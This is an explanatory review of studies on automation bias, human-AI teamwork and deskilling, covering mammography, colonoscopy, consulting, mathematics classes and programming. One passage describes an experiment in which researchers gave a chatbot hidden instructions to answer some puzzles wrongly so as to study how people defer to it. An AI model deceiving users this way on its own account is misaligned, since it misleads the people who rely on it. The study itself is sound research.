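In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of error in readers using a real AI program. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly marked.

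The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the program missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze less often on these cases with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it. The difference was small, so the readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because the program had not marked them.

Wrong marks, however, did not mislead the readers, whose median specificity on healthy women the program had marked rose from 21% to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six of ten without AI to two with it. The program had given its three marks suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

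The study was small, and every reader did the round without AI first, so something other than the program may have changed between the rounds. Readers also saw far more program errors than they would in a normal clinic. Still, the results suggest a danger in how MASAI divides the work. If the program gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the examination, expecting to find nothing.

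An invented example shows how a program can cause such errors and still help overall. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and a radiologist without AI finds 71 of the cancers. The program marks 85 of them and misses 15. Using it, the radiologist finds 90% of the marked cancers but only 39% of the unmarked ones, which is about 82 in total.

- Among the marked cancers, the radiologist finds 0.90 × 85 = 76.5.
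- Among the unmarked ones, the radiologist finds 0.39 × 15 = 5.9.
- The total is about 82, or 11 more than without AI.

With the program, the radiologist misses cancers in about five women that would have been found without it. The program raises the radiologist's detection rate by 19 percentage points for the cancers it marks and lowers it by 32 for those it misses. If *m* is the share of cancers it misses, the program helps overall when 19 × (1 − *m*) is greater than 32 × *m*, which means that it misses fewer than about 37% of cancers. This assumes that marked and unmarked cancers are equally hard to find without AI, and that the radiologist behaves the same way however often the program fails.

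Researchers have to measure whether a real program meets this condition in use. American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas. The radiologist Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. One way to avoid misleading radiologists is to hide the program's result from them. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI program read each examination independently, and a high score from the program sent it to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' judgement but gives up the reduction in readings achieved in MASAI.

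### Beating the better of the two

The MASAI trial compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists using AI did better than the AI would have alone. That is a harder standard, which most combinations of people and AI do not meet.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that each compared people, AI and the two together on the same task. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

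To gain from a second opinion, a person has to recognise when to accept it, as two of the experiments illustrate. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the other, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The people who knew birds could tell when the AI was probably wrong. The people reading hotel reviews had little evidence to judge by, so when they overruled the AI they often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

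This matches the wider pattern, in which combinations of people and AI tended to gain where people were better than the AI alone and to lose where the AI was better. The combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content such as text, although a small share of the experiments involved creating anything.

The results varied widely, so an average across such different tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and mid-2023, so few involved a modern chatbot. With a stronger AI, a person and an AI together could be more accurate yet fall further short of the AI alone, because people would have more right answers to overrule. That shortfall matters only if someone would let the AI decide alone. A hospital that wants a doctor to make the final decision will care more about whether the doctor does better with the program than without it.

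### Consultants, doctors and puzzles

Chatbots will answer almost any question in fluent prose, so users have little warning of where the advice is weak. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and others worked without AI.

On 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. The researchers designed another task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. It asked for a recommendation to a company, and the figures were misleading unless the consultant also read the interview notes carefully. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, and those with GPT-4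 were 19 percentage points less likely to. These were professionals doing their usual kind of work, so inexperience can't fully explain the drop. But because the researchers designed the task to be hard for GPT-4, the result doesn't show how often consultants meet similar ones.

Doctors in a trial by Goh and colleagues had the opposite problem. Sánchez reports that 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Like the people judging hotel reviews, the doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone, but they also gained almost nothing from using it. The trial did not measure why, but they may have written poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

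In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their three experiments, 1,372 participants answered puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give wrong answers to some of the puzzles.

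Participants with access to a chatbot consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants with access were also more confident, even after errors. Paying for correct answers and giving immediate feedback improved results but did not remove the pattern.

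These experiments show that the errors Skitka found with a simple cockpit aid also occur with chatbots. But "surrender" may be too strong a word for some of what happened. When little is at stake and the chatbot is usually right, people save effort by accepting its answers. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer see no reason to check it.

### Advice that radiologists cannot inspect

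Outside the laboratory, professionals may ignore a program's advice instead of following it. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina spent time with radiologists in a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Three departments there used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without explanation. This made the radiologists less certain, and they had to decide how to respond while more patients waited.

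Only the lung specialists regularly took the tool's results into account in their final judgements. They had worked out ways of questioning its results, such as going back to the scan to look for what the tool might have responded to. Lebovitz and her colleagues call this "engaged augmentation". Radiologists in the other two departments did not question their tools in this way or use the results in their decisions, so they were in effect working alone.

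Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) observe in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* that medical professionals are especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they have little information for questioning them. The hospital radiologists often had just as little information but didn't follow the tool's suggestions. Confidence may explain the difference. Dratsch's beginners doubted themselves and trusted the system, while the hospital's specialists could rely on their own judgement. Both groups responded to the tool as a whole because they could not tell its good advice from its bad.

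Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its advice is quick to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why AI helped in MASAI and hardly helped the doctors with GPT-4, although no trial has yet tested the idea directly. Quick checking does not help with a cancer that the program fails to mark, because the radiologist has no spot to check and must search the whole image. AI saved radiologists about 48,000 readings in MASAI, and a hospital could use some of that time to search unmarked images more carefully.

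## Colonoscopy in Poland: do experts lose skill?

The Swedish mammography trial could not show whether the program had changed the radiologists' own skill. A Polish study was better placed to do so because it had data on how often experienced doctors found growths in the bowel before their clinics introduced AI, and how often the same doctors found them afterwards on days when the AI was off.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining on a screen, mostly while pulling the tube back out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that are not cancer but can turn into it. Removing them during the examination helps prevent bowel cancer.

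A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that this is because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the lining.

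Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon. The doctor then decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to look behind the folds.

### The same doctors, before and after

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial where the date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give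 doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

| Period and software | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction, no software | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After introduction, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

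The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. They were still using the software on other days, although Fortune (2025) described the drop as what happened once doctors had the tools taken away. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, called the result surprising and thought over-reliance might be part of the cause.

The table also shows how a trial could exaggerate the benefit of AI. After the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas 2.9 percentage points more often with it on than with it off, but still less often than before they had used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

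### How much of the fall could be chance

If every examination were independent of the others, the uncertainty would follow from the four numbers for examinations without AI. The standard error of the difference between two rates is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

With *p*₁ = 0.284, *n*₁ = 795, *p*₂ = 0.224 and *n*₂ = 648, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. A fall this large would be unlikely by chance alone.

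But examinations by the same doctor are not independent. If one doctor performs worse over a winter, this affects all of that doctor's examinations, so the 648 examinations carry less information than 648 independent ones would. Suppose, for illustration, that the doctors' true changes varied around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 19 doctors doing equal numbers of examinations, this variation would add a standard error of 10/√19, or 2.3 points. The combined standard error would be about 3.2 points, and the interval would run from a fall of 12.4 points to a rise of 0.3, which includes no change.

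Budzyń and colleagues partly dealt with this problem. Their statistical model allowed for some doctors finding more adenomas than others throughout, and they still estimated that the odds of finding one were 31% lower after the introduction, with an interval from 11% to 47% lower. But as they describe it, the model assumes that the odds changed by the same factor for every doctor, and the results suggest they did not. The rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, which could easily be chance, and from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors. If those five had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six.

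The size of the fall also varied by centre. Rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and by 0.8 and 3.8 points at the other two. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist, argues in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* that experts may have more skill to lose. But Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large falls at the better centres, since a rate that is unusually high partly by chance is likely to be lower later.

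### Different patients, and more of them

The doctors also examined different patients in the two periods. Adenomas are more common in older patients and in men. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, but more of them were men (45% instead of 38%). The age difference would tend to lower the number of adenomas found, and the higher share of men would tend to raise it. The model adjusted for both.

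Adjusting for why patients came is harder, because the records lacked a reason for 37% of the examinations. In a Norwegian study of the same question, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients who were returning after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 30% of those with symptoms. A modest shift in the unrecorded reasons could therefore account for part of the fall in Poland.

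The suspension of Poland's national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 could have caused such a shift. The four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. If patients further down the list had milder complaints, fewer of them may have had adenomas.

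The centres had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing out the tube. Zhou considers this an important gap, because doctors who hurry find less. The doctors may have hurried through the longer lists, or they may have been no busier than before, because they no longer saw the screening patients.

Doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). They found six cancers before and eight after. If the later patients had been much healthier, these figures should have fallen too, so they count slightly against that explanation. They also fit the possibility that doctors had started to miss small adenomas, because large growths are easier to see. But neither inference is strong, because there were only about 90 advanced adenomas in all.

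### Lost skill, less attention or different patients

The fall has at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something that researchers could check.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Doctors do worse even when they try hard, and for some time after they stop using the software | Scores on the same kind of recorded videos before and after months of use |
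| Less attention when the software is off | Doctors search less carefully on those days but still do well in a test | Withdrawal times and eye movements on days without it |
| Different patients or workload | Detection also falls with the software on, and at clinics that never had it | Detection rates for the same months at Polish clinics without it |

Lost skill seems the least likely of the three. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, so they had plenty of practice. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested mostly kept their hand-flying skills with far less practice. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost a fifth of their detection rate after using the software about half the time for a few months.

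Reduced attention takes much less time to develop. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when the software was on. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov interpret this as a sign that doctors wait for the box instead of searching systematically. But the experiment measured what doctors do with the software on, and this habit could explain the Polish result only if it persisted on days when the doctors knew that no box would appear.

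Inattention on those days also doesn't explain why detection was only 25.3% with the software on. Trials had led doctors to expect a rate about eight points above their usual one, but these doctors' rate was three points lower than before the software was introduced. A change in patients would lower the rates both with and without the software, and so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for. However, the three-point drop could also be due to chance.

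A letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), published under the same title as the study, suggests another possibility, which they call skill reallocation. If the software reliably points out polyps, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole lining or judging which growths matter. This would be harmless until the software failed, and then dangerous if nobody had kept up the skill of spotting polyps unaided. The Polish study did not measure those other parts of the job, so it can't show whether the doctors got better at them.

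In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori say that their study generates a hypothesis but does not settle it. In the study, they and their colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions in a random order. Detection rates from clinics that never bought the software would be quicker to obtain. The suspension of screening was national, so those clinics may have seen a similar change in their patients. If detection rates there also fell, AI was probably not the main cause.

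### No lasting loss in Norway or Japan

The Norwegian study is the closest thing to a replication. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Because adenomas need confirmation in a laboratory, the study used a simpler measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

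| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. Three of them found polyps less often after using the software than before, and three found them more often. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but the researchers could not show a lasting gain or loss. Some of these doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had up to two years of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

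Pedersen and colleagues note that the doctors they tested had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a lost skill. But the two studies also counted different things, so if the Polish doctors mainly missed adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres, the Norwegian measure would not have shown the same loss.

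A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), came closer to the Polish arrangement. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues put the software in half of one hospital's examination rooms, and the doctors worked both with and without it for three years. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over time, and the others stayed about the same.

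*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use of the software does not deskill doctors. It also notes that the study covered a single centre and that some of the study's authors developed the software. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, so the study can't rule out that the software caused some loss of skill that ordinary learning outweighed.

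Henry and East noticed a more troubling difference in the Japanese results, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group answers that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to overlook them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers had not measured. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens their own reassuring result, because if matching failed to make the patients alike in one respect, it may have failed in others.

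### What the software adds

The risk of losing skill matters more if the software brings little benefit. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. The gain was much smaller for advanced growths, at 12.7% with AI and 11.5% without it.

Results from ordinary practice are less consistent. At Zhou's own hospital, Stanford, the detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it after a three-month trial. Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, studied an Australian hospital that had the same product as the Polish centres. Four doctors who used it in most of their examinations improved from 29% to 41.9%. Two who used it every time started at 64.2% and showed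 no gain in their detection rate, although they found more adenomas per patient. Doctors with low rates may have more to gain. Doctors in trials may also take more care because they know researchers are watching. This would raise detection with and without AI and make trial results a poor guide to an ordinary clinic.

Finding more adenomas may also prevent less cancer than older research on detection rates implies. That research compared careful doctors with less careful ones. Henry and East point out that software that marks tiny growths already in view raises the detection rate without making the inspection more thorough. The software also leads doctors to remove more polyps that would never have become cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports a 39% increase for one harmless type. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal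 Cancer*, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths, so the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it in 2025. According to Siddique, the association had favoured the software in an earlier draft but changed it after public comments.

Suppose a clinic uses the software for only some examinations, and detection rises by eight points when it is on, as in the trials, and falls by six when it is off, as in Poland. The clinic then finds adenomas more often overall if it uses the software in more than 6/(6 + 8), or 43%, of its examinations. But if the doctors in the trials' comparison groups had also lost six points, the true gain would be only two, and the clinic would need to use the software in more than 75% of examinations. On the Polish figures alone, detection was lower than before even with the software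 on, so no amount of use would have been enough.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular work or simulation with the software off, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to have some manual control in every shift. The Polish doctors already had far more unaided practice than such a schedule would normally provide, so if AI did cause the fall, practice alone did not prevent it. They also propose that hospitals track detection rates with and without AI separately. This would reveal a fall across a whole clinic, but a fall in a single doctor's rate would take much longer to identify. Over 100 examinations, a doctor whose true rate is 25% could easily record anything from 17% to 33% by chance.

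## Learning with AI: a mathematics class and a programming exercise

The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had learned to find adenomas long before they had software to mark them. Someone who trains with such software from the first day may never learn to work without it. This is called never-skilling. It is easy to overlook because a beginner with a good tool can produce much the same work as someone who understands the job. Researchers detect it by letting people practise with AI and then testing them without it.

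### A mathematics class in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

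Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with more detailed instructions. Teachers supplied the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the instructions told the model to give hints but never the full solution.

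In one problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get a complete solution. GPT Tutor would ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

| Average score out of 100 | Textbooks and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
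| Exam without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The scores for the AI groups are estimates adjusted for differences in students' earlier grades, teachers and graders. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 marks out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for that loss runs from about 1 to 10 marks. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. The interval for its effect on exam scores runs from 3 marks lower to 2 marks higher, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

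Students did not appear to learn wrong methods from GPT Base, although it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. They did no worse in the exam on problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to solve by a wrong method. Learning wrong methods from it would have been an example of what *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls "mis-skilling", in which a person acquires a flawed skill that looks like real learning.

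Copying explains the results better. Students know arithmetic well, so if they had followed the working, they should have caught arithmetic errors more often than faulty reasoning, but both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", whereas students with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and increasingly tried their own answers over the four sessions.

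Bastani and colleagues report that students with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A school that judged the programs by practice marks or student opinion would have adopted both.

The exam came straight after practice, so it doesn't show what students remembered a month later. GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, while GPT Base had neither, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A newer model would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but that alone would not stop students from copying.

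### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who already had a skill and needed to extend it. They did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools and so had no commercial reason to want the result they found. All 52 participants used Python, a programming language, at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once.

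Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. The other half worked from the written instructions and examples. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding how Trio works.

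The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments. Anthropic's summary gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which cancelled out the time it saved them.

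The largest gap between the groups was on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had practised what these questions tested. Four of the 26 programmers without AI did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI did, so judging the groups only by finished work would have favoured the one that learned less.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant.

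| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
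| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 69%. The two programmers who questioned the assistant after it wrote their code otherwise worked almost the same way as those who just had it write everything. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so someone curious enough to ask why the code works might have scored well anyway. The more inquisitive users avoided the loss but did only about as well as the programmers without AI, so the study doesn't show that the assistant helped anyone learn.

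The researchers had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In an early trial on another recruitment site, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in a further trial despite explicit warnings. In the main study, the AI group had a chat assistant for at most 35 minutes. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, because a programmer who uses an agent may not need to think through each question at all.

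### Giving up sooner

In the Turkish exam and the programming quiz, people without AI may have done better simply because they had practised more. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* whether AI also makes people less willing to try. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. About half had an assistant based on GPT-5 beside the problems. The solutions were already loaded into it, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems, which they could solve or skip.

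| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with an entry test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people who could not do fractions could reach 3 by copying from the AI. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. The second experiment replaced this rule with a short test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The evidence that people solve fewer problems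 after using AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more often.

In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the people who never had AI. This resembles the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but the way people used the AI may not explain the difference. People who had the assistant but said they did not use it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it. Not using an assistant is unlikely to make someone better at fractions, so these people were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined from the start, which an entry test of three easy problems failed to detect.

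Participants also earned the same fee whether or not they solved anything, so some may have stopped trying. That can't explain the result in Turkey, where the exam counted towards students' grades. Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after taking the AI away and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months.

A widely publicised study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in the brain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, which recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. The more help people had, the less closely connected the activity in different brain regions was. In the first session, 83% of the chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. The study has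 not passed peer review, and a published comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documents problems in its analysis and reporting. Even sound measurements would show only that people did less of the work, which is the purpose of a chatbot, not that they had become worse at writing.

### How practice disappears at work

A school can schedule practice, but at work beginners often get it only because someone needs their help. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) shows what happens when that need ends, based on two years of observing surgery at five sites and on interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

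Open surgery takes more than one pair of hands, so a trainee holds tissue out of the way, later closes the wound, and gradually takes on harder parts of the operation under the senior surgeon's supervision. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon control all the instruments from a console, so the trainee spends most of the operation watching. The robot removes the work through which surgeons used to learn, even though it does not operate by itself or make any decisions.

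Beane found that only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot. Those who did specialised in it early, and their general training suffered. They also rehearsed on simulators, studied recordings of operations, and found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, which hospital rules discouraged. Keeping the controls may well be the senior surgeon's right decision for the current patient, but it leaves the trainee with less practice, which is worse for the trainee's later patients. This effect can't be seen in any single operation.

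AI can take practice away from junior workers by answering their questions as well as by doing their tasks. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use, because the AI answered those questions. They still asked about the firm's own conventions and the overall design. Most felt that they learned faster but more shallowly, and one said that lessons from the AI were easier to forget than lessons from a mistake. These are impressions from a few people, and they may be wrong, as the Turkish students' impressions of their own learning were.

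Employers' data can't settle the question either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use at work show people applying skills they already have, but reveal little about whether newcomers are forming any. Controlled experiments do measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper claims only that nobody is collecting the data that would show whether AI is eroding learning across the economy, not that it is.

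### When people learned from the machine

In some workplaces, people have retained what they learned from a machine. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers for *Generative AI at Work* (2025). An AI system read each customer's text chat and suggested replies, using patterns from the company's most successful workers. Workers using it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained the most.

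When the system sometimes failed, workers remained more productive than they had been before they first used it, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains. Workers chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so keener learners may have followed them more often, and ordinary experience could explain part of the improvement. But if workers had merely relied on the system to think for them, their performance should have fallen back during the outages, especially among those who had followed it most closely.

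Professional Go players also improved after machines surpassed them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a modern Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human moves rose markedly after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years, so the players were not just memorising what programs had played. Because a program judged the moves, the study may overrate those in a program's style. The players also compete without assistance, which gives them a strong reason to study.

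Calculators once raised similar fears in schools. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills in calculation and problem-solving. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) found an exception among nine- and ten-year-olds, whose basic skills seemed to suffer from sustained use. Aimee Ellington (2003) found clear gains when students could also use calculators in the test, and mixed results but no harm when they couldn't. Only tests without a calculator can reveal never-skilling, so this evidence is reassuring but does not show that students who learn with calculators always calculate better without them.

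A chatbot can also write good teaching material. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to solve mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference in learning between the two hint groups was not significant. A person had to check ChatGPT's hints for errors before they were used.

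### Help that leaves the learner something to do

The call centre workers learned even though the AI gave them finished replies, which is evidence against a simple rule that AI should never give answers. One difference from the mathematics class is that the workers could reuse the replies. A worker who remembers a good explanation of a common fault can give it to the next customer who reports that fault. The answer to one fraction problem does not help with the next, so the student needs to learn the method, and copying the answer does not teach it.

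The effect of a tool on learning seems to depend on whether it takes over the step that the person is trying to learn. A calculator does the arithmetic in a problem about interest rates but leaves the student to decide what to calculate. It would be a poor aid for a child learning to multiply. Go players choose their own moves first and compare them with the program's later. This explanation fits the studies, but nobody has tested it across such different activities. The best direct evidence is still the Turkish experiment, because it assigned GPT Base and GPT Tutor at random.

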